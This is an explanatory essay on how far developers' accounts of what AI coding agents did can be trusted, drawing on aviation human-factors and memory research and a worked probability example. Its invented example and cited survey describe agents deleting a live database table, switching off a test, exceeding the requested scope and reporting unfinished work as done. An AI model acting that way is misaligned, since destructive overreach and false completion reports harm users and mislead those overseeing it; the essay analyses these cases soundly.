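# How reliable are people's accounts of what their AI tools did?

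## What an operator's account claims and what it can be checked against

An operator is someone who uses, directs or supervises a machine, and an operator's account is whatever that person later says or writes about what the machine did. It could be a pilot's statement to investigators or a remark over lunch about what a chatbot did to a spreadsheet. Other people usually have little else to go on. Knowing how far to believe such accounts has become more important with the spread of agents, which are AI systems that use tools to take actions such as editing files or running commands. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites an industry survey in which 31% of software developers used agents in 2025, and a smaller follow-up that put the figure at 59% in April 2026.

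In an invented but ordinary example, a developer tells a colleague, "I told the agent to fix the failing test, it got confused and deleted the table, and I lost a day." A test here is a small program that checks whether other code works, and a table is a set of rows in a database. Developers have published real cases of this kind, some much worse. The developer's sentence contains five separate claims, and some are much easier to check than others.

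### Five claims in one sentence

Operators' accounts can be checked against records, which are data that a system captured during the work. A session log contains the messages, commands and outputs from one stretch of work with an agent, and a version history contains the successive saved states of the code.

| Claim | Words in the example | Record that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer asked for | "fix the failing test" | Messages in the session log, standing instruction files |
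| What the machine did | "deleted the table" | Commands in the session log, the database's own log, backups |
| Who did which part | "it … deleted" | Permission requests and answers in the session log |
| Why the machine did it | "got confused" | None that settles it |
| What it cost or saved | "I lost a day" | Timestamps, version history |

A log shows the exact wording of the request. A developer who reports asking an agent to "fix the failing test" may have typed "get the tests passing, whatever it takes". The agent may also have worked from a file of standing instructions that somebody else wrote months earlier. The log doesn't show what the developer meant, which is often what complaints about agents are about. Of the 203 developers whom Wu and colleagues surveyed, 65% said they stepped in because an agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, and 57% wanted agents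 to pause when instructions were ambiguous. Nobody can tell from the complaint alone whether the agent failed to follow a clear instruction or was given a vague one, but a third person who reads the exact wording has a fair chance of working it out.

Records are most useful for checking what the machine did. "Deleted the table" could mean that the agent removed the table, emptied it, or ran a reset script that rebuilt the whole database without its data. The table may have been in a test copy that nobody needed. A database log could distinguish these events, but the version history could not, because it tracks code files and, as Wu and colleagues point out, a command can delete data without leaving any trace in the code. So the check is possible only if somebody kept the right record and is willing to open it. Only 20% of their respondents reported logging or auditing what agents did. The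 low figure probably has more to do with how few people look at records than with how few records exist, since some coding tools save a session file automatically, and researchers have worked with records from millions of sessions of one agent, Claude Code.

"It deleted the table" also attributes the whole deletion to the agent. Coding agents often ask permission before they run a command, and a developer who clicked "yes" was partly responsible for the deletion but may not remember approving it. In the survey, 64% of developers often approved at least one of seven types of action, including destructive commands, without close review. Those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were almost as likely to do this (61%) as the rest (67%), and the gap could easily be due to chance. A log can record the approval and its time, but not whether anyone read the request. If the agent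 connected to the database with the developer's password, the database log will misleadingly list the developer as the one who deleted the table.

A log can't settle whether the agent deleted the data because "it got confused". It does record the text the model had to work with, which can narrow the possible reasons. That text might include an error message that recommended a reset, or a settings file that listed the live database as the test one. The developer could also rerun the task without the misleading line to see whether the agent still deletes the data. The result would be weak evidence, because an agent's output varies from run to run and the company may have replaced the model in the meantime. Even a clear result would only show what the deletion depended on, which is less than most people mean by "confused". Some agents print reasoning as they work, and the log keeps that too,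 but it is more output from the same model and may not describe the process that produced the command.

The developer's claim to have lost a day can be only partly checked. Timestamps might show that the developer was restoring a backup from ten in the morning until six. But "lost" compares that day with one that never happened, in which the developer fixed the test by hand or the agent fixed it in five minutes, and timestamps can't confirm that comparison. Even if the claim is true of that day, it can be a poor guide to the agent's effect over a month. Of the developers surveyed, 83% said agents reduced their workload, and half of the whole sample both said this and rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding.

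### Two witnesses or one

Besides the operator's account and the record, there is a third source, the agent's self-report. This is what the system outputs about its own actions or reasons, typically in a summary at the end of the task. Although the three sources are distinct, the operator's account often borrows from the self-report. The developer may have been in a meeting while the agent worked, and the log may run to thousands of lines, while the summary is a paragraph of plain English that appears when the developer wants to know what happened. In the survey, 58% of developers found it very or extremely demanding to track changes across files, sessions or agents. One of them in effect asked for a better self-report, wanting the agent to "clearly explain what it changed before asking me to approve it".

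The borrowing matters because the summaries can be wrong. Of the developers, 41% said they often encountered agents that reported a job as finished when parts were missing or broken. A developer who says "it fixed the test" after reading such a summary is repeating the agent's claim, even though it sounds like a firsthand observation.

An operator's explanation of why the agent did something may also come from the agent. Suppose the developer asked "why did you delete the table?" and the agent replied with an apology for misreading a settings file. If the developer then tells a colleague "It got confused," that is a paraphrase of the agent's output. The colleague may find the apology in the log and take it for confirmation, although it is the statement the developer was repeating. To check the explanation, the colleague needs the command itself and the database's response, because the agent's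 description of the command is still self-report even when it is stored in the log.

The survey figures are operators' accounts too. Wu and colleagues say that their frequencies reflect what respondents perceived, not observed behaviour. They recruited volunteers, largely through LinkedIn and the survey platform Prolific, and did not aim for a representative sample. They kept only 203 of 583 submissions. Five of the rejected submissions came from respondents that identified themselves as bots or language models, and another included an answer that began "A strong survey response would be". The 41% is therefore decent evidence that false completion messages are a common experience, but it doesn't measure how often agents produce them.

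### False statements and omissions

An operator's account can contain errors, and it can omit things the operator never noticed. A developer might say the agent deleted a table when the database log shows that it only emptied it. In the same session, the agent might also have switched off a test and read a file of passwords without the developer noticing. Everything the developer tells a colleague may then be correct but still leave the colleague with a badly incomplete picture.

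An investigator can find false statements by looking up each of the account's claims in the record. Finding omissions requires listing everything the agent did, according to the record, and checking which items the account leaves out. An investigator who checks only the claims could score an account as perfectly accurate even if it leaves out most of the session.

Surveys cannot close this gap, because they capture only what developers noticed. 51% of the developers said they intervened because an agent changed more than they had requested. They probably missed other cases, since 51% found it difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with what agents produce. So when an account mentions no problem, the weight it deserves depends on what the operator could see. "Nothing else was damaged" is some evidence if the developer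 read the log, but very little if they read only the summary. An operator can miss an event because they never had an automation surprise (the moment of noticing that an automated system is doing something unexpected), or can fill in what they didn't see with a folk theory (an informal explanation built from experience and hearsay).

### Why safety researchers ask about ordinary days

The largest omission is what the agent did on days when nothing went wrong. The developer told the story because a table vanished. The same agent may have run much the same commands on forty earlier days without anyone mentioning it.

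Safety researchers have complained about this pattern for years, mostly in aviation and medicine. *From Safety-I to Safety-II* (2013), a white paper from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, defines Safety-I as the view that safety means as few things as possible going wrong, a view that leads people to study failures. Steven Shorrock, a human-factors specialist who edits EUROCONTROL's magazine HindSight, estimates in its *Learning from Everyday Work* (2020) that safety specialists spend around 90% of their time on unwanted events and the run-up to them. He bases this on his contact with practitioners in many countries.

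In the same issue, the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel argues that accidents are the worst material to learn from and everyday work the best. Learning requires opportunities, and accidents are rare. It requires cases similar enough to generalise from, and serious accidents tend to resemble each other less than minor ones do. It also requires a way to verify that the lesson worked, which after an accident means waiting for a similar situation to recur. Everyday work does better on each count. An account of only the table's deletion can't show whether the developer had been approving reset commands unread for weeks before one finally ran on a live database, or whether the agent had never run such a command before.

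Accounts of ordinary work also avoid hindsight bias, which usually distorts accounts of accidents. Richard Cook, writing in HindSight, holds that knowing the outcome makes the events before it look more conspicuous than they were to the people involved. He adds that everything practitioners do is a gamble, including what turns out well. Before the accident, the developer would have described clicking "yes" as routine, but now it either looks reckless or is left out of the account.

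Hollnagel's argument depends on his stated assumption that things go right and go wrong in basically the same way, with no special causes that lie dormant until the accident. It is unclear whether this holds for AI agents. A model might handle a thousand sessions well and fail in the next for a reason that none of the thousand would have revealed. Pak (2026) also cautions, in *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale*, that researchers established the classic effects of automation only with trained operators in bounded domains, which raises a wider doubt about borrowing from this literature at all.

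### Work as people imagine it, do it and disclose it

The same researchers have terms for the difference between a job and an account of it. In *Can We Ever Imagine How Work Is Done?*, Hollnagel (2017) defines work-as-imagined as people's explicit or implicit assumptions about how work should be done. Work-as-done is how somebody actually does it, either once or routinely. The distinction goes back to French ergonomics of the 1950s. In *Work-as-Imagined and Work-as-Done*, Hollnagel and Clay-Williams stress that one can compare the two without insisting that either is right. In the example, the developer imagined that the agent would read the test, correct a function and run the test again, but the work as done included a command against a live database. The developer's expectation rested on a mistake about what Hollnagel calls the world-as-imagined, the conditions that people suppose to exist.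 The developer thought the agent could reach only a test copy.

Hollnagel also separates people's ideas about their own work from their ideas about other people's. People plan and do their own work in the same place and at the same time, so they quickly notice when the two don't match and adjust. He thinks it is practically impossible to predict or describe how work that others do somewhere else will unfold. He had managers and front-line staff in mind, but a developer who gives a task to an agent and goes to a meeting moves from the staff's position to the manager's.

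How much credit an operator's account deserves depends on what the operator experienced directly. Hollnagel and Clay-Williams describe work-as-done as the direct experience of those who do the work, whose understanding is detailed and precise. That is a good reason to listen to a nurse or a controller over the person who wrote the procedure. The developer has that kind of knowledge of what they typed, what appeared on the screen while they watched, and how the repair went. They have no such knowledge of commands that ran while they were away, so their understanding of those commands is more like a manager's than a nurse's.

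What the developer tells a colleague is an example of what Shorrock (2020), in *Three spaces for work-as-disclosed*, calls work-as-disclosed, meaning what people say or write about work and how they do so. It tends to differ from work-as-done because people lack knowledge of the work, because technical detail is hard to convey, or because they fear the consequences. The developer may have said "deleted the table" because they had not seen the command, or to spare the listener an explanation of reset scripts. Or fear may have led them to leave out that they gave the agent the password to the live database, against the team's rules. In slides for an aviation safety group, *Work-as-Done, Proxies & Archetypes*, Shorrock (2024) uses the label Taboo for work that people do but don't disclose, and asks his audience what they would be reluctant to tell outsiders. Elsewhere, Shorrock observes that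 people speak up less when they feel nobody will hear them. A reader can't tell from the account alone whether something was left out through fear or ignorance, but a better log helps a developer who did not know what happened and does little for one who is afraid to say.

The record is still not identical to the work. In *Proxies for work-as-done*, Shorrock (2020) argues that practically every attempt to understand work relies on stand-ins for it, and his later slides include both work-as-measured and work-as-disclosed among them. A session log can contain every command and still omit the phone call in which a manager told the developer to hurry. *Rethinking learning from incidents in healthcare*, a 2026 proposal for reviewing hospital incidents, similarly argues that patients are often the only people who see their care across every service, and that clinical records cannot replicate their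 view. Developers can be in the same position when they use several tools that each keep a separate log, because they may be the only ones who saw the whole day. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 91% used at least two agents.

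## How an account can go wrong between the event and the telling

Before a developer tells a colleague that the agent "got confused and deleted the table", they have to notice that something happened, understand what it was, remember it, settle on a cause and decide how to tell it. Each step can introduce an error, and an early error usually survives the later steps, since a developer who never saw a command can't remember it. Most of the research on these steps was done in cockpits and psychology laboratories, and little of it was about AI agents.

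### Noticing

Pilots of automated airliners have stock questions for the moment when the aircraft does something odd, such as "What is it doing now?" and "How did I get into this mode?" Sarter, Woods and Billings, in a 1997 chapter, called such moments automation surprises, and they included cases where the autoflight system fails to do something the crew expected. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, list three conditions that make surprises most likely when they coincide:

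1. The machine acts without an immediately preceding command from its human partner.
2. The operator's mental model, which is their working idea of how the machine behaves, has gaps.
3. The machine gives weak feedback about what it is doing and what it will do next.

The developer's session meets all three. One typed sentence set off a long run of commands, the developer wrongly believed that the agent could reach only a test copy, and the feedback was a paragraph at the end. *Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (2024) describes a related danger, a system whose actions suit its model of the world when the real world is different. An agent that resets a live database because a settings file lists it as the test database fits that description well.

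Woods and Sarter found that crews usually discovered a misunderstanding about the automation when the aircraft flew past the point where it should have started down or through the altitude where it should have levelled off. They seldom discovered it from the displays, even though these showed what the automation was doing. As one pilot put it, "changes can always sneak in unless you stare at it". An operator's direct observation therefore tends to begin with the consequence. The developer saw an error page where customer records should have been, and unless they were watching during the preceding hour, whatever they say about it is reconstruction.

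The cause may also lie well before the surprise. In *Sensemaking following surprise in the cockpit*, Rankin, Woltjer and Field (2016) interviewed 20 airline pilots, who described 48 surprises. In one of them, the crew had forgotten to switch on the second autopilot during the approach. This made no difference until they broke off the landing, which disconnects the autopilot on that aircraft if only one is on. The nose rose as it would have under autopilot control, so the crew went on believing the autopilot was flying. A pilot who described only the climb would have left out the earlier mistake that caused the autopilot to disconnect.

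It also gets harder for developers to notice what a tool is doing when it matters most. Woods and Sarter point out that operators have more information to process when there is trouble or the tempo is high, and that clumsy automation adds its own demands at the same moments. Developers may therefore be worst at observing the parts of a session that a colleague most wants to hear about.

### Understanding

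*Models of Automation Surprise* (de Boer and Dekker, 2017) compares two rival models of why operators miss or misread what a machine is doing. Parasuraman and Manzey proposed the older one in 2010. In their model, when a machine has worked well for a long time, its operator becomes complacent and checks less. The operator also develops automation bias, relying on the machine's output instead of checking other available information. The operator's attention drifts, and they lose track of the situation. The model is normative because it evaluates operators against an assumed best way to divide attention.

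Rankin and colleagues emphasize interpretation. In their model, an operator always has a frame, a current understanding that guides what they expect and where they look. A surprise is an observation that doesn't fit the frame. The operator may then dismiss the observation, stretch the frame to cover it, compare several possible frames, or stop trying to explain it and focus on regaining control.

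The models imply different faults in the developer's later account. If the developer was complacent, the account will have gaps where they didn't check the agent's work, and they will have trouble judging how large those gaps are. Parasuraman and Manzey also expect that a single contradiction can greatly reduce trust. A developer who trusted the agent on Monday could say by Wednesday that it had been reckless all along. In the sensemaking model, the developer did check, but what they looked for depended on what they already believed. Their account can be detailed and coherent but still wrong, because their frame determined which details they noticed.

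In a case from one of Rankin and colleagues' interviews, a first officer was alone in the cockpit when a fuel imbalance warning came on. He found a 600 kg difference between the tanks, concluded that fuel was leaking, and took out the checklist for leaks, which included items for ruling out other causes. When the captain came back, the first officer presented the problem as a leak, and soon both were convinced. They followed the checklist and shut down a healthy engine. The actual fault was a damaged cross-feed valve, which is part of the plumbing connecting the two sides of the fuel system. Neither pilot noticed that the fuller tank still held as much fuel as it had before take-off. If someone had interviewed them before a mechanic looked at the aircraft, both would probably have reported a leak and cited the warning and the tank reading as evidence. Rankin and colleagues connect the case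 to earlier findings that people stop searching for causes once they have a plausible explanation.

Operators don't always reach an explanation. Another captain in the interviews got a warning that his airspeed sensors disagreed, although every indicator showed the same speed. More faults followed, the aircraft began to climb during its descent, and after three or four minutes of confusion he switched off the automation and flew by hand. Afterwards he had no theory about the cause. An account like his has some merit because it keeps the observations separate from guesses about what caused them.

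De Boer and Dekker concluded from a survey of 200 airline pilots that the sensemaking model fits better, although complacent pilots may be unlikely to report their own complacency. We probably don't need to choose between the models to judge a developer's account. The developer may have ignored most of the log because the agent had always been reliable, and then misread the one line they looked at. It helps to ask them what they checked and what they thought was happening before they learned about the table.

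*Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises* provides evidence on the size of the gaps in operators' mental models. Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe gave airline pilots written scenarios in which a properly working autoflight system did something unexpected, and asked them to explain it. They analysed answers from 178 pilots, each of whom saw three of five scenarios.

| What the aircraft did | Pilots whose explanations were all acceptable |
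|---|---|
| Overshot the radio beam leading to the runway after a sharp turn | 83% |
| Kept climbing after the pilot selected a lower altitude | 49% |
| Ignored a turn command just after take-off | 48% |
| Failed to join the approach after a change of runway | 29% |
| Missed altitude limits on a correctly programmed descent | 21% |

In the easiest scenario, a pilot flying by hand would run into the same difficulty. The two hardest depend on calculations the flight computer performs out of sight. Neither rank nor flight hours predicted who would do well, even though the captains averaged almost 11,000 hours. Fewer than 5% of the pilots rated their knowledge of automation as small or very small. The pilots were explaining hypothetical events from a page, so the percentages are weak evidence of the error rate in real accounts, but the pattern is still useful. A developer can probably explain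 why an agent acted on a misleading error message, because the message would have misled a person too. They are much less likely to work out that an early instruction had dropped out of the text the model was working from during a long session.

### Remembering

The developer is relying on memory by the time they talk to a colleague, and much of what the colleague wants to know is who did what. They may ask whether the developer or the agent typed the reset command, or whether the developer discovered the wrong settings file or read about it in the agent's apology. Answering these questions takes source memory, which is memory for where something came from.

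The main theory of source memory is the source monitoring framework, which Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (1993) set out in *Source Monitoring*. According to the framework, memories normally carry no label stating their origin, so people infer it from the memory's features. *Monitoring what is real* gives the example of someone who remembers the sound of a news story but no pictures, and so attributes it to the radio. According to Johnson and Mitchell, in an encyclopedia article also called *Source Monitoring*, memories of perceived things tend to contain more detail about sights, places and times, while memories of imagined things tend to contain more traces of the mental effort involved. But some dreams are more vivid than some waking events, so this usually reliable inference is sometimes wrong.

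According to the framework, people confuse sources that produce similar material because its features no longer show which source it came from. *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Landau and Marsh in which participants alternated between solving word puzzles and copying material that the experimenter supplied. Participants later attributed much of the material to the wrong source. People usually recognise what they produced better than what they read, so they can remember content well without remembering who produced it. The sources of code are hard to tell apart because an agent often imitates the style of the file it is editing, and the developer then edits the result.

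People can also mistake the ease of processing a sentence for a sign that they wrote it. Zindulka and colleagues suggest that language models may create especially convincing illusions of authorship because their text is so fluent. Fluency isn't always misleading, though. *Examining the relationship between processing fluency and memory for source information* found that people more often gave the correct source for items they had identified faster. Fluency probably misleads people most when they have little other evidence about the source.

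Poor attention during an event damages memory for its source more than memory for the event itself. A developer who was half-listening to a meeting when a database reset ran may correctly remember the reset but not who started it. They can still give a confident answer, because people also choose the source that seems most plausible. *Source memory for advertisements* gives the example of someone who decides they must have read a statement in a left-wing newspaper because it matches the newspaper's politics. A developer who thinks of agents as reckless will likewise tend to attribute a reckless command to the agent. Such guesses work well for typical events but badly for the unusual ones that people mostly tell stories about.

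Participants in *Testing the Motor Simulation Account of Source Errors for Actions in Recall* remembered actions they had watched as ones they had performed, and the reverse. Those were bodily actions, and it is unclear how far the result extends to commands in a terminal, where typing and watching feel quite different but leave the same text on the screen. If it does, the developer could take credit for the agent's repair or blame the agent for their own command.

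Retelling may make an account less accurate. *Erroneous memories arising from repeated attempts to remember* (2004) reports that source confusions can increase when people go back over their memories without considering where each item came from. Each time someone tells a colleague the table story, they could mix the agent's explanation into their own memory of what happened. They may even remember seeing evidence that was never on the screen.

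### Assigning causes

"It got confused" is a causal explanation, and psychologists have long debated how people produce such explanations. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people may have little or no direct access to the higher mental processes behind their own behaviour. People may not know that something influenced them, or even that their response changed. When asked why they did something, they report the causes they judge plausible.

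In one study that Nisbett and Wilson describe, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings that were in fact identical. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when giving reasons for their choice, and when the researchers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered. People don't usually think of a stocking's place on a table as a reason to choose it.

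*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed earlier research selectively and that their data could reflect participants' responses to the demands of the experimental situation. It also disputes one of their main arguments, that participants and outside observers were drawing on the same common assumptions because they explained the participants' behaviour in much the same way. But a participant with perfect self-knowledge would also agree with an observer who guessed well.

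Ericsson and Simon gave the most useful reply in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), which specifies when verbal reports are sound. People can reliably report what they are attending to at the time, as when they think aloud while solving a problem. Their reports become unreliable when a question forces them to infer a process they never attended to. On this view, people can reliably answer "What are you looking at now?" but often not "Why did you choose that one?" Reports collected after a task are also more likely to be distorted by forgetting and invention than reports collected during it.

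All of this concerns people's reports about themselves, and only part of it applies to reports about a machine. The dispute over introspection doesn't apply, since nobody thinks a developer can introspect on an agent's reasons. The developer is in the position of Nisbett and Wilson's outside observer, and like that observer, chooses a plausible cause from a stock of familiar ones. For an agent, that stock is the developer's folk theory. "It got confused" is a natural choice because confusion is a common reason for people to delete the wrong thing. A stray line in a settings file may be like the stocking's place on the table, a real influence that doesn't come to mind.

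Under a slightly modified version of Ericsson and Simon's rule, a developer's report is most credible when it covers what they paid attention to on the screen, such as a command they read or an error message that made them stop. It is least credible about what went on inside the model, which they could only infer. A note written during the session ("it's running the reset script again, no idea why") is therefore better evidence than a fuller explanation given the next day.

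The original debate still applies in full to the developer's account of their own conduct. "I approved it because it looked like the test copy" is a report about the developer's mind. They may have clicked "yes" out of habit and made up the reason later without realizing it.

With an AI tool, unlike with the shoppers, someone can also rerun the task many times with and without the suspect line. Doing so can at least show that a plausible explanation is false.

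### Telling

The developer tells the story knowing how it ended, and this changes what they believe they expected. In a 1970s study, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various outcomes of President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union, and later asked them to recall their estimates. When students believed an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they really had. A developer who says "I had a bad feeling about that command" may be sincere yet have had no such feeling when they approved it, and only something written beforehand could settle the matter.

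Knowing the outcome also affects the people who judge the developer. Woods and Sarter collected typical comments from accident reviewers, who ask how anyone could have missed the critical piece of information. They suggest treating these comments as a sign that people and automation had together turned a minor problem into a serious one, which looks easy to stop only in hindsight.

Accounts that blame a person often leave out other causes. According to *Perspectives on Human Error*, after failures in many industries the interested parties blame erratic individuals for undermining a system that otherwise worked as designed, and they tend to stop looking for causes once they find a person who could have acted differently. Woods and Sarter heard the same from designers of cockpit automation, who said that the system had "performed as designed" and attributed accidents to pilots' "brain burps".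 A machine's owner therefore also has an interest in how a failure is explained, and that interest usually conflicts with the operator's. A company's statement that its agent followed instructions deserves the same scrutiny as a developer's statement that it didn't.

Woods and Sarter think both stories have the wrong form. Their example is the mode error, in which an operator gives an input that would be right in one mode while the machine is in another. The error requires both an operator who has lost track of the mode and a machine that treats the same input differently in each mode. In the case of the table, the developer approved a reset and the agent directed it at the live database. The log could support either "the agent deleted it" or "the developer deleted it", but each sentence leaves out what the other party did.

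Self-interest can also lead people to blame themselves instead of the machine. A developer who persuaded the team to buy the agent may prefer to call the deletion their own mistake. Rankin and colleagues name pilots' concern about their own performance as one source of bias in interviews, and treat the stories they collected as "approximate accounts" that are good for forming hypotheses. Trippe and Mauro (2015), in *Understanding Automation Surprise*, found that pilots reporting to a US safety database were particularly likely to lay out a probable chain of causes when they had concluded that their own actions started it. Reports that blamed a malfunction rarely contained enough information to check. Honesty may be part of the reason, but a simpler one is that pilots know more about what they did than about what a computer did.

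### What one report is worth, and what a second one adds

An operator's account may contain any of these errors. How much it should change a listener's mind depends on how often operators make the same report when it is false.

Suppose that an agent acted without instruction in 10% of its failures. In the other 90% it was following an instruction, perhaps a vague one or one in a file that the operator had forgotten. Suppose also that operators say "it acted on its own" in 80% of the cases where this is true and 30% where it is false. The likelihood ratio, which is how much more often people make a report when it is true than when it is false, is then 80 divided by 30, or about 2.7.

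Among 1,000 failures, the agent acted without instruction in 100, and operators report this in 80 of them. They also report it in 270 of the other 900. That makes 350 reports, of which 80 are true, or about 23%. The same calculation works with odds, where the odds after a report equal the odds before it times the likelihood ratio:

(1/9) × (80/30) = 8/27, or a probability of 8/35 ≈ 23%

So an operator's report that the agent acted on its own raises the probability that it did from 10% to 23%, but the report is still more likely to be false than true. Cases where the agent didn't act on its own are nine times as common as cases where it did, so false reports outnumber true ones even though operators catch most of the real cases. If the operator doesn't say that the agent acted on its own, the probability that it did falls to about 3% (20 cases in 650).

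Reducing false reports would help more than catching more true cases. If operators reported every true case but the false report rate stayed at 30%, a report would raise the probability that the complaint is true to only about 27%. If they still reported 80% of true cases but the false report rate fell to 10%, the probability would rise to about 47%. Asking operators to reread their own messages and the standing instruction files before they complain might prevent some false reports.

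If a second operator watched the same session and says the same thing, how much the second report adds depends on where it came from.

| Reports that the agent acted on its own | Made when true (of 100) | Made when false (of 900) | Probability that it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operator | 80 | 270 | 23% |
| Two operators, independently | 64 | 81 | 44% |
| Two operators, the second copying the first | 80 | 270 | 23% |
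| Two operators, the second copying half the time | 72 | about 176 | 29% |

A second independent report of equal quality multiplies the odds by 2.7 again and raises the probability to 44%. A third would raise it to about 68%. A copied report doesn't change the probability, because the second operator would have repeated the claim whether it was true or false.

Two people's reports are independent if, once the truth is fixed, one report makes the other no more likely. Reports can fail this test even if the two people never speak. If both people read the agent's summary and the summary was wrong, they will make the same mistake. Two developers who share a folk theory about what agents tend to do can also make the same mistake. In the fuel case, the captain's agreement added little support to the first officer's diagnosis because the captain had heard it before he looked at the instruments.

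People seem to be bad at allowing for this. *Experimental and meta-analytic evidence that source variability of misinformation does not increase eyewitness suggestibility* combined eight results on whether false details influence eyewitnesses more when they come from several people than when one person repeats them, and found essentially no difference. This may be because people go by how familiar a claim feels and don't recall how many sources it had. If so, one developer who tells the table story three times could leave much the same impression of consensus as three developers who each saw it happen.

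## Experiments on what people remember of work shared with a machine

In an experiment, researchers can decide when the machine will be wrong, then compare what people say afterwards with what happened. The most useful experiments involved airline pilots, engineering students and people writing with a chatbot. None used an agent, so applying their results to the developer with the missing table takes some guesswork.

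### Remembering signs of a fire

In 1998, Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues published an experiment in which airline pilots flew a simulator from Los Angeles to San Francisco. During the flight, the alerting display falsely indicated an engine fire, and the simulator showed no other sign of one. According to Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), the researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that an engine fire has five other indicators. Nearly every pilot still shut down the engine.

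On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. In the debriefing, 67% of them recalled at least one further sign of fire that had not been there, and they used the remembered signs to justify the shutdown. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, calls this kind of false memory of evidence supporting the machine's message "phantom memory".

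The pilots' accounts would have been hard to fault without the simulator's data. A pilot who says he shut down the engine only after a second sign confirmed the fire warning is describing good practice. An investigator with only that statement would conclude that the pilot had been careful and that the warning had been corroborated. Phantom memory can therefore hide the machine's error as well as the operator's. A developer might similarly say, "The agent told me it was the test database, and the settings file said so too," without having opened the settings file.

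Mosier's explanation is that experience can mislead pilots. They need to check that their instruments agree, and they tend to see the agreement they expect. A real fire usually comes with several signs, so an experienced pilot who reads one expects the rest. But by the debriefing the pilots also had a decision to defend, and their accounts can't show whether they misread the instruments when they made it or filled in the missing signs later.

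The researchers also varied whether pilots would have to answer for their performance, and this made no significant difference. But pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. Mosier takes this as a sign that accountability encourages more careful analysis. The evidence is fairly weak, because the researchers did not assign the feeling at random. Careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable, or pilots may have reported the feeling because they knew they had done well.

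A 2001 study repeated the false fire warning with two-person crews and again found phantom memory. When two pilots have read the same message, their accounts are not independent evidence of a fire.

### Looking at a reading without taking it in

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, questioned people much sooner and logged what each person looked at. In their second experiment, 88 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something broke, an automated aid named the fault and offered to manage the repair. The students could check the diagnosis by clicking on tanks, flow meters and graphs, which each showed their readings for ten seconds.

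At the end of the session, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. As soon as a student accepted or rejected it, the researchers stopped the simulation and asked which readings the student had checked and what those readings had shown.

Eleven students accepted the wrong diagnosis. Six of them had not opened all the readings they needed. The other five had, but four of them could not correctly report what they had seen. Three said the nitrogen flow had been at its standard level, as it would have been if the aid were right, but it was much lower. The fourth could not recall how two readings compared, although he had looked at both, according to the log. The fifth student reported the contradictory readings correctly but could not give a clear reason for following the aid.

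These students made much the same mistake as the pilots, but within moments of seeing the readings, so it seems unlikely that they had forgotten them. The team's first experiment suggests that the cause was poor attention. Students who caught a wrong diagnosis in that experiment spent longer than usual on each reading, while those who missed it spent no longer than when the aid was right. Of the 18 who followed the wrong advice, 11 had opened every reading they needed. Manzey and colleagues compare this to inattentional blindness, in which people fail to notice something they are looking straight at.

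A listener can therefore learn very little from "I checked it", even when it is true, or from an accurate log entry that the developer opened the settings file.

Students who disagreed with the aid remembered the readings much better. Of the 77 who rejected the wrong diagnosis, only four failed to recall all the readings they had checked. The comparison group had only five people, but the difference makes sense because people have to take in a reading to notice that it contradicts the machine. A developer who says "the agent called it the test database, but the settings file named the live one" is probably more reliable about the file than one who says the file confirmed what the agent had said.

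Having seen the aid fail before also helped. Of the 44 students who had seen it give a wrong diagnosis, two accepted one at the end, compared with nine of the 44 who had not. In the longer sessions, students who saw a failure early kept checking nearly all the necessary readings (97%, against 92% for the others), even as their stated trust in the aid slowly recovered. Based on their trust ratings alone, one would have expected them to check less over time.

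### Rating an aid poorly and relying on it anyway

Skitka found a larger gap between what people say about a machine and how they use it. In the first of five studies reported to NASA in *Automation*, 80 students did a simplified flying task on a computer. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and pressed buttons when a gauge went into the red or their aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events. The researchers told this group that the aid could make mistakes but the gauges and map were always right.

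The aid stayed silent on six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, or 41%. Students without one missed 0.18 of the same six, or 3%. On six other occasions the aid told students to do something that the gauges or map contradicted, and they did it 3.92 times on average, or 65%. (Skitka's discussion gives 65% as the aided group's accuracy on the silent events. That doesn't fit an average of 2.44 misses, and may be the figure for wrong prompts in the wrong place.)

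The students nevertheless underestimated the aid. It announced 94% of events, but their average estimate was about 81%. They underestimated the accuracy of its instructions by a similar amount. Someone who read only their questionnaires would expect them to have watched their gauges closely.

People can depend on an aid and still rate it poorly. The students rated the aid after the task, when they had time to think about its mistakes and perhaps to remember the warning that it would make some. During the task, the joystick needed constant attention, and when the aid was silent, little prompted them to check a gauge. They probably relied on the aid more out of a habit of waiting for its prompts than because of a judgement about its accuracy.

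People can also rely on an aid without thinking highly of it. Students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility missed more events (a correlation of 0.44, where 1 would be a perfect match) and followed more of its wrong instructions (0.66). This reliance was reasonable, since students without the aid responded correctly to about 82% of the ordinary events. Even an aid as poor as the one students described would have been about as accurate as a student working without one. With the real aid, students got 89 of all 100 events right, compared with 84 without it.

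Skitka's table of correlations shows that students who thought the aid failed more often made somewhat fewer errors, although her text at one point says the opposite. Three of the 40 students with the aid contradicted themselves within one questionnaire, saying that it was 100% reliable but also estimating that it had failed some of the time.

A developer who says "I never trust that thing, it gets one job in five wrong" may be exaggerating both how often the tool fails and how carefully they check its work.

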